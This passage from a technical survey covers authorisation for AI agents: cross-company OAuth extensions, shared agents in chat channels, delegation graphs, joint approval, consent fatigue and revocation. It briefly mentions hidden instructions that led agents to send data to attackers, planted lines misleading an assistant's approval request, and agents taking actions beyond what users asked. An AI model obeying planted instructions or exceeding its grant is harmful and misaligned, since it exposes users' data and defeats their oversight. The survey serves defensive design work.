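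Missions work alongside all four modes because the person server can check a request against Ana's mission no matter how the reviewing company grants access. The protocol is still an individual draft by Hardt.

### A combined draft for agents

The integration framework that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026 tries to build a complete system out of OAuth parts. It combines six: agent authentication, identity across domains, user consent, policies written in Rego, evidence of consent, and delegation chains. Ana's order would work like this:

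1. The assistant sends the reviewing company's authorisation server an ID token for Ana, its own workload credential, and a proposed policy, such as one order of up to 200 euros.
2. The server checks all three, then replies that it needs Ana's approval and includes a link.
3. The assistant opens the link in Ana's browser. The server shows her the operation as it has understood it, and she accepts or refuses. Meanwhile, the assistant keeps asking the server for a result.
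4. If she accepts, the server issues an access token. It contains her identifier at the reviewing company, the assistant's identity, the policy, and a signed record of what she saw and how she confirmed it.
5. When the assistant places the order, the review service runs the policy.

Ana has to do more than under the Identity Assertion grant, but the reviewing company's own server asks for her decision.

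Step 1 conflicts with the specification it relies on. Liu and colleagues send the ID token itself to the other company, citing the Identity Assertion grant. But Parecki and colleagues write that an ID token is not for a server in another trust domain, and they require the assistant to exchange it for a different kind of token first. Parecki co-wrote both drafts, so a later version may well correct this.

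The proposed policy creates a risk for the company that receives it, because the company has to run code sent by a program it does not control. Liu and colleagues have the server limit the policy's size and block functions that use the network. They assume the agent's program is trustworthy but its language model is not.

Companies can adopt the framework in stages, starting with fixed tokens and agents that vouch for themselves. For access across domains, though, Liu and colleagues require the full flow with consent and evidence. Their draft is informational and due to expire on 7 January 2027, and several of the parts it combines are also individual drafts.

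### Permission to make contact in SAGA

The reviewing company may also want to control which agents can contact its agent. SAGA, a research system by Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), separates this decision from the permission that covers later requests. Users register their agents with a central service, the Provider, and set a contact policy for each. When Ana's assistant tries to contact the reviewing agent, the Provider checks the reviewing agent's policy and, if it allows contact, gives the assistant a one-time key. The two agents use the key to set up a shared secret, and the reviewing agent issues a token that is valid for a limited number of requests and a limited time. The assistant attaches this token to each request, so it doesn't have to contact the Provider each time.

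Syros and colleagues tested SAGA on several tasks, with agents in different parts of the world and with both local and cloud models. They report that SAGA added little delay and did not make the agents worse at their tasks.

Limits on time and number of requests stop a stranger from flooding the reviewing agent and let that agent's owner easily cut off an agent that misbehaves. They do not determine whether a particular request is acceptable. If the assistant is allowed ten requests, one could be an order for 5,000 euros, and another rule would have to catch it. SAGA also requires both companies to trust a shared authority, its Provider, much as the Identity Assertion grant does.

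### Extending OAuth or starting afresh

Kasselman and colleagues want to build on existing standards. They argue that many agent projects are reinventing existing mechanisms in isolation, which risks incompatible software and wasted work. For access across domains, they recommend identity chaining or one of the specifications derived from it. Liu and colleagues also extend OAuth, but add far more to it.

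Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, now argues that agents need something else. An OAuth client has no identity of its own because each server issues its own client identifiers, so GitHub does not recognise one issued by Google. Developers could manage this by registering with each service by hand, but agents find services as they work. Agents may also need a new authorisation decision hours after the user set the task, and a way to explain why they are asking for it. In Hardt's view, workload identity standards do not solve this, because they work within a single company's trust domain.

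McGuinness is somewhere in between, having co-authored the Identity Assertion grant and a task record for OAuth but also asked whether AAuth could be the fresh start.

OAuth's supporters can partly answer the point about identity, because a client can now use a web address as its identifier everywhere. Hardt's point about decisions partway through a task is harder to answer. Kasselman and colleagues recommend an existing OpenID protocol that sends the user an approval request on another device, but acknowledge that it is not well suited to confirmation in the middle of a task.

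The two sides are also converging on some of the technology. AAuth signs every request with HTTP Message Signatures. Flanagan reports that the OAuth group spent its 14 September meeting on a proposal to use the same signatures to bind OAuth tokens to keys.

If a company's suppliers already accept its single sign-on, extending OAuth is probably the better choice, because identity providers and applications already support it. The case for AAuth is stronger when the parties have no existing relationship. However, a new protocol does not resolve whether to trust the person server's claims about consent, which is harder than recognising an unknown party's agent.

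### Whether the other side's consent was real

If Ana says she never ordered the review, the reviewing company can use the Identity Assertion grant to show that her employer's identity provider vouched for her and for the assistant's access. The grant may also record when and how she logged in. This doesn't show that she knew about the order, because an administrator may have approved the connection months before she thought of the report.

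A thief can also exchange a stolen token for a grant with a valid signature. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend that the employer's server check whether the application presenting a token is entitled to use it, but accept that some deployments will not make this check.

The consent record that Liu and colleagues propose also includes the text on Ana's screen and the fact that she clicked a button. But the authorisation server, not Ana, signs the record. In this case, that server belongs to the company that profits from the order, so her employer might reasonably doubt the record in a dispute. In AAuth's PS-asserted mode, the reviewing company might have doubts instead, because it has to rely on a person server that Ana's side chose.

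This may be good enough between companies with a contract. The reviewing company sends the bill to Ana's employer, which can sort out internally whether she agreed. A freelance reviewer who has never heard of the employer has no assurance that it will pay.

### Whether a restriction keeps its meaning

Let s be a permission in the employer's terms, T(s) its translation into the reviewing company's terms, and ⟦·⟧ the set of actions that a permission allows. Narrowing survives the border only if

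⟦T(s)⟧ ⊆ ⟦s⟧.

Neither server can easily check this alone, because each can interpret only its own vocabulary. Schwenkschuster and colleagues require the employer's server to verify that the grant requests no more than the original token allowed. But the employer's server makes that comparison in its own terms, before the reviewing company interprets the grant. They write that both sides must also agree on what the claims mean.

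In Ana's case, `review:order` means one review of one report. The reviewing company's closest scope, `orders.create`, might also allow a monthly subscription. The assistant could then start a subscription that Ana never authorised, even though both servers had followed the specification.

Her spending limit has a similar problem, because "200 euros" may or may not include tax.

Sending the policy itself, as Liu and colleagues do, avoids translating it into a scope. The reviewing company then runs the same rule that Ana's assistant proposed. But the rule tests values that the review service supplies. If the service reports prices before tax, a limit on `amount` can let through an order that costs more than 200 euros with tax.

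### How much the proof reveals

Evidence passed between organisations carries personal data. A server can leave out data the other organisation doesn't need. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a bank that passes a customer's transaction limit to a payment company but removes the customer's premium account status. They also warn that companies may apply the rules differently, so that users cannot tell what has been shared with whom.

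Some disclosure is hard to avoid, because the reviewing company needs something it can use to find Ana's account. Parecki and colleagues recommend including her email address or the identifier that the reviewing company already has for her. The assistant carries the grant and can read it, so it might learn identifiers for Ana that it would not otherwise receive. A public list of the identity providers a company trusts would also reveal who its customers are, so Parecki and colleagues forbid authorisation servers from disclosing such lists in their public metadata.

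More detailed evidence of consent reveals more information. If Ana's screen said "Buy a review of the draft report on the Larsen merger", a faithful record of her consent would reveal the merger to the review service, which might keep the token in its logs. Liu and colleagues recommend using operation identifiers instead of such descriptions. This protects the client, but a record that Ana approved "operation 7731" is much weaker evidence that she understood what she was buying.

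A delegation chain can also reveal to outsiders which agents a company uses and how they work together. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the final service a summary when it does not need the whole chain. The service would then have to trust whoever wrote the summary.

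## Agents that answer to several people at once

Until now, Ana has been the only person instructing the assistant. Once other people are involved, three situations can arise:

- Several users share one agent. Ana and her colleague Ben might both instruct it in the same chat channel.
- One action needs consent from several parties. The finance department might have to approve a payment that Ana has already approved.
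- One agent receives authority by several routes. Two of the assistant's helpers might both delegate work to the same reviewing agent.

When users share an agent, a service has to determine whose permissions apply. If an action needs joint consent, the service has to check who has approved it. If the agent receives authority through several routes, the service has to decide whether the permissions combine.

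### Whether any protocol supports shared agents

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation, states that "no popular protocol exists to support shared agents" (South, 2025). OAuth lets a program act for one person with some of that person's permissions, but a shared agent may post its output where many people can read it. In South's example, a chief financial officer (CFO) has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the CFO can, and it may disclose salaries to channel members who aren't allowed to see them.

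The finding still appears to hold. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August, compares OAuth with the needs of eleven use cases for agents, none of which involves several people sharing one agent. *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends OAuth to groups of agents working on one task, rather than groups of people.

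Companies and open-source projects have built shared agents with their own access rules. These rules differ, and some would let Ben see information he has no right to.

### Ana, Ben and the staff folder

Suppose Ana may read a market folder and a staff folder, while Ben may read only the market folder. Both instruct the same agent in a shared channel. Let R(u) be the folders that user u may read, and s the person who is currently asking. The agent could be allowed to use any of these:

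- what either may read: R(Ana) ∪ R(Ben) = {market, staff}
- what both may read: R(Ana) ∩ R(Ben) = {market}
- what the current speaker may read: R(s)

If the agent may use everything either of them may read, it will summarise the staff folder for Ben when he asks. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, calls this kind of rule "any-of", because one relevant person's authority is enough. It treats any-of as unsafe when a system adopts it silently. Its default is "all-of", and a designer who wants any-of for some class of action must declare it and specify who qualifies.

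Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, argues that an agent should use only information that everyone who will see its output is allowed to read, including people who never speak. This check happens before the agent retrieves anything, so restricted material, such as the contents of a staff folder, never reaches the model. Kolhe prefers this to scanning finished answers for sensitive data.

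This rule protects the staff folder but stops Ana from using it in the channel, even for her own work. Each additional member can only reduce what the agent may read. If Carla joins and may read only the staff folder, the three have no folder in common, so the agent can use neither folder. The rule also depends on knowing the audience in advance. If the channel shows its history to new members, someone who joins next week can read answers that the agent wrote for a smaller group.

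Kolhe, who leads product strategy for AI agents at the identity company Okta, supports the argument with four critical vulnerabilities from 2025. These are weak evidence for the rule because none depended on a colleague with less access reading the agent's answer. In three, hidden instructions caused an agent to send data to an attacker's address, and in the fourth, an attacker impersonated a user. South's CFO example is closer to the problem, but it is hypothetical.

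Under Slack's developer guidance, *Agent design*, an agent should not read or use anything that the person currently invoking it could not access on their own. Ben's request for the staff folder therefore fails. Ana's succeeds, but if the agent replies in the channel, Ben can read the reply.

Slack adds that agents should be "audience-aware" in channels and should share private information only in direct messages, private channels or messages that only one person can see. A private channel does not keep the staff figures from Ben if he is in it. The agent may also still have the figures in its working text when Ben asks the next question. It can then answer without opening the folder again, so the file store never receives a request that it could refuse. Slack's guidance covers this case because it also forbids using the information, but the agent's developer has to enforce that.

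### Permissions that belong to the channel

Another approach gives the agent its own permissions. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes a product that puts the company's model, Claude, into shared Slack channels. Anthropic argues that when several people direct an agent, no one person's permissions are always the right ones. Claude therefore has its own account in each connected system. An administrator sets its access for the whole workspace and can change it for individual channels.

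Claude uses no personal credentials in the channel, so the channel cannot expose documents that only Ana's account can open. Other systems also record Claude's account in their logs instead of hers. But if the channel's profile includes the staff folder, Ben can ask Claude to read it. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls it unusual. Tenable, a security company, shows Claude reading from a connected code repository in a channel where it responds to any member.

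Administrators can limit a channel's profile to what its least-privileged member may see. This applies the both-may-read rule by hand, and it works for Ana and Ben because Ana may read everything Ben may. The right limit is less clear once Carla joins, since neither she nor Ben has less access than the other. Anthropic also reports that the teams who benefit most give Claude generous access from the start, which conflicts with limiting the profile this way.

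Anthropic plans to add a check on the person asking, so that Claude acts only if both the channel's profile and that person's own permissions allow it. CNOE's *Contract* (2026), a specification for an open-source agent platform, already requires both. This stops Ben from getting material from the staff folder by asking for it himself. But if the channel's profile includes the folder, Ana can still ask for it, and Ben can read the answer.

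Keycard's *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent* separates the decision to fetch an answer from the decision about who may see it. Keycard's reference design authorises the fetch, but its audience check "remains unfinished".

The table shows what happens when each of them asks about the staff folder in the channel.

| Whose permissions the agent uses | Source | Ana asks | Ben asks |
|---|---|---|---|
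| Either person's | *SARC*, only if declared | Answers, and Ben can read it | Answers |
| Only those that everyone shares | Kolhe | Refuses, although Ana has access | Refuses |
| The current speaker's | Slack | Answers, and Ben can read it unless the reply is private | Refuses |
| The channel's | Anthropic | Answers if the profile includes the folder | Answers if the profile includes the folder |
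| The channel's and the speaker's | CNOE; planned by Anthropic | Answers if the profile includes the folder, and Ben can read it | Refuses |

Only the option in the second row keeps the folder's contents from Ben regardless of what the administrator puts in the profile, and it does so by refusing Ana. South says there is no standard method for finding the permissions that all users in a channel share. Fine-grained rules can help, but South warns that they are complex to implement.

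### Delegation as a graph in *Overlaying Governance*

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) of Huawei developed a model that can represent several people delegating to one agent. It builds on relationship-based access control, which derives permissions from recorded relationships. For example, Ben can read a document because he is a viewer of the folder that contains it. The model adds agents and delegations to the same records, so a company can keep its existing rules for people.

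The model adds three types to the users and folders that a company already has. An agent is a separate principal that never counts as a user. A session is one running instance of an agent. A scope is a context such as a project or department, and one scope can sit inside another. For Ana and Ben, the records might be:

```
ana            delegatee  team-agent
ben            delegatee  team-agent
session-1      actor      team-agent
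project        holder     session-1
market-folder  in_scope   project
staff-folder   in_scope   project
market-folder  viewer     ana
market-folder  viewer     ben
staff-folder   viewer     ana
```

The first line records that Ana has delegated to the team agent. The third and fourth record that the agent has a running session and that this session is active in the project. Software then derives further relations from these records:

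| Derived relation | What it contains |
|---|---|
| can_execute_on_my_behalf | Every agent that a user's delegations reach, directly or through other agents |
| ags_in_scope | Agents with an active session in the folder's scope or a scope above it |
| chain_agents_for_view | Agents reached by delegation from anyone who may view the folder |
| delegated_agent_viewer | Agents in both ags_in_scope and chain_agents_for_view |
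| can_view | People who may view the folder, plus the agents in delegated_agent_viewer |

For a folder o, let H(o) be the people who may view it, S(o) the agents in its scope and D(o) the agents reached by delegation from its viewers. Then

can_view(o) = H(o) ∪ (S(o) ∩ D(o)).

The team agent is in S(staff) because its session is active in the project. It is in D(staff) because Ana may view the folder and has delegated to the agent. It can therefore read the staff folder, even though Ben has no access.

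These definitions produce the either-may-read rule whenever two people delegate to the same agent without further conditions. The check compares an agent with a folder, regardless of who is asking. In the basic schema, a session records its agent but not the user who started it, so Ben could start the session that puts the agent in scope while Ana's delegation supplies the permission. The problem does not arise if Ana and Ben use agents with separate identities.

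Ibrahim and Li prove two properties of the model. First, adding agents never changes what people may do, because agents are a new type and the added rules can only grant permissions to agents. Second, if an agent may view a folder, at least one person who may view it has delegated to that agent, directly or through a valid chain, and the agent has an active session in a suitable scope. The second property follows from the formula, since an agent cannot belong to H(o) and so must belong to both S(o) and D(o). This prevents an agent from gaining access that no person delegated, but it does not require everyone who will see the agent's answer to have access to the folder.

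Delegation in the model can be full, restricted to certain actions or resources, subject to conditions, or limited in duration or in how many times an agent may pass it on. It can also require authorisation from several principals. Ana could, for instance, delegate for one hour, after which the agent would lose the access it has only through her.

Ibrahim and Li tested the model's speed on artificial data patterned on Google Drive and Slack. The largest test had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 recorded relationships. With agents, the median time for a check rose from about 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds, but the mean more than doubled, so some checks became much slower. Only the runs with agents included updates as well as checks.

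These delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to respond. But the benchmark sent random permission checks, with no language model and no attacker, and Ibrahim and Li verified only a small sample of the decisions by hand. The results show that a company could run such a permission model without much delay, but not whether its rules suit people who share an agent.

### Routes that split and rejoin

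An agent can also receive authority by several routes when Ana is the only person involved. Her assistant might start one helper to edit the draft and another to check its figures. If both helpers then delegate work to the same reviewing agent, that agent receives Ana's authority through each of them, and a diagram of the delegations looks like a diamond.

The Delegation Chain draft by Liu and colleagues covers only linear chains and leaves diamonds to possible future extensions. It gives no reason, but the format suggests one. Each entry in its list has one delegator and one recipient, and follows from a single earlier entry. The reviewing agent has two delegators, so its authority would have to follow from two earlier entries, which the list does not allow.

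A different format would still have to define what the combined authority means. Let A₀ be the assistant's permissions, and A₁ and A₂ the permissions that the two helpers pass on. If the reviewing agent receives A₁ ∪ A₂, it may be able to do more than either helper could, although never more than the assistant, because

A₁ ⊆ A₀ and A₂ ⊆ A₀ imply A₁ ∪ A₂ ⊆ A₀.

If an agent receives only the permissions that both helpers grant, A₁ ∩ A₂, it may be unable to do anything. For example, one helper might let it read only the draft, and the other only the figures.

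The reviewing agent could instead hold two tokens, each with its own linear chain, and use whichever one fits a request. But neither token alone would cover an operation that needs both permissions, such as copying a corrected figure into the draft. A service that receives one token also cannot detect that the other exists.

The inequality above depends on both routes starting from the same A₀. When Ana and Ben delegate separately, no shared A₀ limits their combined grants, and the agent may end up with authority that neither could have given it alone.

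*Overlaying Governance* can represent both cases because its graph allows any number of routes to an agent. One valid route is enough for access, so withdrawing one route does not end access while another valid route remains.

Shared limits are harder to handle because agents that each stay within the limit can still overspend together. A shared record of spending would prevent this, but the agents may belong to separately administered domains. Chen and colleagues give the example of a flight agent and a hotel agent in separate domains that share one travel budget, and they find no standard way for both authorisations to refer to one total and enforce it. They credit Song and colleagues with addressing centralised authorisation for groups of agents, but that work does not cover independent authorisations from several domains.

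### Forms of joint approval

Suppose Ana's employer requires someone else to approve the payment for the review as well. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) describes such rules as sets of people or services whose signatures are sufficient together. For Ana's payment, the sets might be {Ana, finance} and {Ana, manager}. Let 𝒬 be the collection of sufficient sets and Σ the principals who have signed. The payment may go ahead if

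some Q in 𝒬 satisfies Q ⊆ Σ.

Ana must sign even if finance and the manager both have. The payment tool checks the signatures itself, so an agent cannot satisfy the rule by reporting that finance has agreed. The principals must also hold their credentials independently, because one person with two keys could supply both approvals.

*SARC* treats a similar purchase as an all-of case. The purchase goes ahead only if the requester has authorised it, the manager has approved it and finance has released the budget, and none of them has withdrawn.

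*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) adds vetoes for changes that agents propose to a system. Its rule has three outcomes:

1. The system rejects the change if anyone with a veto rejects it, or if the number of rejections reaches a set limit.
2. Otherwise, it approves the change if enough evaluators approve.
3. If neither condition applies, it escalates the decision.

Riskier changes need more approvals or a more varied group of evaluators. They may also need human review, which suggests that the evaluators need not be people.

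*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a two-of-three rule for releasing funds. The possible signers are the user's assistant (A), an underwriter who insures the job (U) and the human user (H). The rule is

release = A ∧ (U ∨ H).

Releasing the money requires the assistant's signature and one other, from either the user or the underwriter. The assistant and the underwriter can therefore release it without the user, so requiring two signatures doesn't guarantee that a person has approved the payment. The signatures cover the job's identifier and a hash of the agreement, so approvals of different terms cannot count towards the same payment.

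Ibrahim and Li also allow a delegation to require, say, two approvals out of three. Their model cannot count approvals itself, so a trusted outside component must count them before it records the delegation. Their speed tests did not cover group approval.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* comes closest to testing joint approval with agents, because it includes joint approval in a task for several language-model agents. An agent in the task can request a payment, seek verification first or do nothing. Anthropic's planned feature for approving a single sensitive action involves only one user, so it would not provide joint approval.

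The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June that the AuthZEN group had adopted a draft called the Access Request and Approval Profile. The draft covers actions that a policy cannot permit until something else happens, such as an approval or consent.

The approvals may also have to come from different companies. Chen and colleagues describe a telecom operator that assembles a network service from several suppliers, each with its own authorisation rules. OAuth requires the operator to request access tokens one at a time and has no standard way to request them all together while specifying which agent receives which permission.

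### When the user, the operator and the resource owner disagree

Ana's grant has to stay within her employer's policy, and Zhou and Zhang also let resource owners add their own restrictions. If Ana asks the assistant to send a supplier's price list to her client and the supplier forbids it, the assistant lacks permission even if her employer has no objection.

A system also has to know which restrictions apply to an action. *SARC* requires each restriction to include a declaration of whose authority must be present before the system can evaluate it. For example, the system cannot check a contract between two parties against an action that only one of them has authorised. Without this declaration, the system might run the check and find nothing to enforce. Legal requirements usually apply to everyone involved, and operational rules to the party that set them.

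Resource owners cannot apply special rules to agents they cannot recognise. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Charlie lets an AI research assistant use his subscription to a database of academic papers. It downloads hundreds of papers, and the database wrongly flags the downloads as an attack and locks his account. Charlie has the right to use the database, but its owner has no reliable way to set a lower download limit for his agent than for him.

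A conflict can also arise when the database adds its own AI summariser. Charlie might accept the summariser but refuse outside agents, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues want users to be able to consent to each separately. But a service's built-in AI features typically bypass its authorisation system, so there is nowhere to record Charlie's refusal of them.

Two users can give a shared agent conflicting instructions that each is authorised to give. If Ana tells the agent to send the report today and Ben tells it to wait, a permission check cannot choose between them, because it would allow either instruction. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) treats such conflicts as decisions on behalf of several principals with different roles, preferences and levels of authority. Its benchmark, Muses-Bench, tests 26 models on following instructions, protecting privacy and coordinating between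 users.

### People who granted nothing

The staff folder contains information about employees who have never used the agent. Chen and colleagues call such a person a data subject, meaning someone described by the data who neither owns the resource nor takes part in the authorisation. An access token can identify Ana and every agent acting for her, but OAuth has no standard way to indicate that the data is about someone else.

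A company could add a field identifying the employee to a structured permission request, but another company's software would not be able to interpret the field. Chen and colleagues' requirements include letting data subjects authorise access and recording what authority permits it, but they do not propose a mechanism.

An agent's actions can also affect people whose data it never reads. If it cancels a meeting, everyone who planned to attend has to change their plans. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent should govern effects on people who have never interacted with the agent. It says an agent acting for several parties needs group consent and negotiation, but bystanders are not among those parties.

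*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) sets out a strict answer, in which everyone with a stake in a decision must authorise it. Let sᵢ be person i's stake in the decision, and cᵢ be 1 if that person consents and 0 otherwise. The share of the total stake that has consented is

q = (s₁c₁ + … + sₙcₙ) / (s₁ + … + sₙ).

The strict rule requires q = 1, while a weaker version accepts any q at or above a chosen threshold. If the staff folder describes 300 employees and each has a stake, a single refusal would block Ana's report under the strict rule. If all the stakes were equal, a threshold of 0.9 would let the report go ahead despite up to 30 refusals.

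Someone also has to decide who has a stake and how large it is. If the system sets a person's stake to zero, that person has no say, so a mistake about who is affected leads to a mistake about what is authorised. *The Axiom of Consent* therefore requires anyone who applies the rule to justify how they chose the people and measured their stakes. Even then, a recorded "yes" could have come from an employee who is happy to be in the report or from one who saw no acceptable way to refuse.

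## Permission over time: approval, revocation and combined actions

Most permission checks cover one request at one moment, but an agent's work can last for hours, and some of its effects come long after the check. For example, an employee who agrees on Monday to appear in Ana's report may withdraw consent on Tuesday, before the report is sent.

### Actions that outlive their permission

Zhou and Zhang describe several ways for this to happen, and all of them could arise in Ana's task.

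| Case | What goes wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | Ana approves the finished report at ten, and the mail service holds it until three. At noon she learns that the client's contact has left the company. | Checking the approval and the recipient again just before sending |
| Retry | The assistant pays 150 euros, receives no confirmation and pays again. | Giving both attempts the same identifier, so that the payment service treats the second as a repeat |
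| Sub-agent still running | Ana cancels the review, but the reviewing agent keeps reading the draft. | Withdrawing the permission that the assistant passed on |
| Copied data | The assistant loses access to a folder but still has its figures in its notes. | Controlling where the copy may go |

### Approval through CIBA

Ana's employer may want her to confirm the final message hours after she set the task, when she is no longer at her desk. OpenID's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets a program request this through the authorisation server instead of through her browser:

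1. The assistant's program asks the authorisation server for Ana's approval. It can include a short message, such as "Send the finished report to the client".
2. The server sends a notification to her phone.
3. She approves or refuses there. Meanwhile, the assistant can continue with other work.
4. The program learns the result. In poll mode, it asks the server at intervals. In ping mode, the server tells it that a decision is ready to collect. In push mode, the server sends the result itself.
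5. If Ana has approved, the program receives a token for the operation.

South recommends CIBA for risky operations that the original grant did not cover, because the user can answer when convenient and the server keeps a record of the answer. But the message in step 1 comes from the agent's side, so if a planted line has misled the assistant, the message may convincingly describe the wrong action.

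An assistant could also ask Ana in its own chat window. Kasselman and colleagues say a "yes" there does not count as authorisation until the authorisation server turns it into a grant. Otherwise the mail service would have only the assistant's word that Ana agreed. CIBA is poorly suited to confirmation in the middle of a task because it assumes the client starts the exchange.

### A denial that someone can resolve

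McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, starts from the service's side. The first draft, from June 2026, extends AuthZEN. Suppose Ana's employer requires a manager's approval for any payment to a new supplier, and the assistant tries to pay the reviewing company 150 euros. The engine could reply:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-381",
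    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "expires_at": "2026-12-05T12:10:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The gateway must block the payment, just as it would after any other refusal. The extra fields only tell it that it may ask for approval, and until when. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The gateway submits an access request that repeats the details of the payment and the identifier `eval-381`.
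2. An access request service checks that the request matches the refused payment, and returns a handle for tracking it.
3. The manager approves through whatever system the company already uses. This may take days, and another program can pick up the handle if the first one has stopped.
4. The gateway sends the engine a new request that includes the approval.
5. The engine evaluates the new request under the policy in force at that moment. It must also check whether anyone has withdrawn the approval.

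The payment can therefore fail even after the manager approves it. If the finance department barred the supplier while the request was waiting, the engine denies the request, and its response can indicate to the gateway that retrying is pointless. The OpenID Foundation compares the profile to CIBA, but notes that an automated system may give the approval instead of a person.

Someone who copies an approval's identifier cannot use the approval, because the engine has to confirm that it matches the current person, action and resource. The amount is less secure because it was part of the context in the earlier AuthZEN example, and the profile ties an approval to a context field only if the engine has marked that field as relevant. If the amount is not marked, the engine could apply the manager's approval of 150 euros to a payment of 1,500 euros to the same company, unless another rule prevented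 it.

The second evaluation must also happen shortly before the action takes effect to protect Ana. If the engine permits a message at ten but the mail service holds it until three, the original problem returns.

McGuinness's profile lets an approval cover a class of later requests, because agents may need so many permissions that separate approvals would overwhelm people. The service has to check that each approver is eligible, but the profile does not define what the approver sees.

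### Consent fatigue

People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. In an Anthropic test that Hyrax describes second-hand, people blocked only 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The test is better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate among users of Anthropic's coding agent. Those users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they may read a plan more carefully than a single command.

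Many people avoid the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

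Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether standing rules work better. In the study, 113 participants without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a model reviewed the actions for a second group. A third group wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never".

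The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than when people had to approve each action, and 14.5 points lower than with the model's review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful, though a session of 18 actions is too short to show what happens after hundreds of actions. Yan compared three complete designs, so the results do not show which difference between them mattered.

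Better information in the prompt seems to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed 80 volunteers an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe, through four different screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
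| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The one-sentence summary may have had no effect, since the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They made only 12 decisions each and half of the requests were unsafe, so someone who meets one unsafe request in a thousand would probably do worse.

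*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. A system that learned Ana's preferences from her clicks might therefore wrongly infer that she wants every payment to go through.

### Short-lived tokens and active revocation

Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires. The simplest substitute is to make permissions expire quickly. If the assistant's tokens last five minutes and Ana cancels the task one minute after a renewal, the assistant can continue for up to four more minutes. The authorisation server then refuses to renew the token if it knows about the cancellation. Kasselman and colleagues favour short lifetimes partly because companies then don't need to run a separate revocation system.

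Four minutes is a long time for software. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest estimating the exposure as

v(TTL + δ),

where v is the rate at which the agent acts, TTL is how long old permissions remain usable, and δ is how long news of a withdrawal takes to arrive. An agent that makes two calls per second, with a TTL of 300 seconds and a δ of 10 seconds, could make 620 calls after someone has withdrawn its permission.

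Active revocation is meant to shorten the delay. OpenID's Shared Signals Framework lets systems notify each other of security events, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers events that affect current access, such as the end of a session. If Ana's employer disables her account, its identity provider can send an event to the file store, the payment service and the mail service. Kasselman and colleagues say each recipient should then reduce access, for example by ending sessions, discarding stored tokens or re-evaluating its policy. They require this "without undue delay" but set no time limit.

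A service receives these events only if it subscribes, which the draft makes optional. If the reviewing company does not subscribe, its own token for the assistant will keep working until it expires. The draft's example events also concern sessions, accounts, tokens and risk levels, so cancelling Ana's report without affecting the assistant's other jobs requires something more specific.

South describes revocation as largely unsolved for chains of delegated tokens, especially those such as macaroons, which have no central record of who holds them. South therefore suggests limiting how often, as well as how long, an agent may use a credential.

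| Method | When access ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | When the token expires and the server refuses another | A fast agent can do a lot in the remaining time |
| Shared signals | When each service receives the event and acts on it | Services that do not subscribe learn nothing |
| Limited number of uses | After the last permitted use | Someone has to predict how many uses the task needs |

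A credential that works once is probably the best choice for a single payment. When an agent needs to read two folders over an afternoon, the number of requests is hard to predict, so short-lived credentials and shared signals suit the task better.

Ending an agent's access does not remove the agent. South warns that an agent whose tokens have all expired may still be registered with several services, where an attacker could revive it. A company that retires an agent should therefore delete its identity everywhere.

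### Revoking one link in a delegation graph

Cancelling one delegation is harder when routes split and rejoin. For example, the assistant's editing helper and checking helper might both ask the same reviewing agent to read the draft, and that agent might also use a table tool.

```
Ana -> assistant -> editing helper  -> reviewing agent -> table tool
                 -> checking helper -> reviewing agent
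```

If the editing helper withdraws its request, a system that cancels everything downstream will cut off the reviewing agent and the table tool, and the checking helper's work will stop too. Liu, Yu and Jiang call this over-revocation. If there were no checking helper, both the reviewing agent and the table tool should lose access, but a system that can revoke permissions only inside the employer's own domain may miss them. This error, under-revocation, is the more dangerous of the two.

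VERA, short for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, specifies exactly who should lose access. Let G be the graph of delegations, and reach(G) the agents that at least one unbroken route connects to a trusted starting point, in this case Ana. Revoking the link e should remove access from

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

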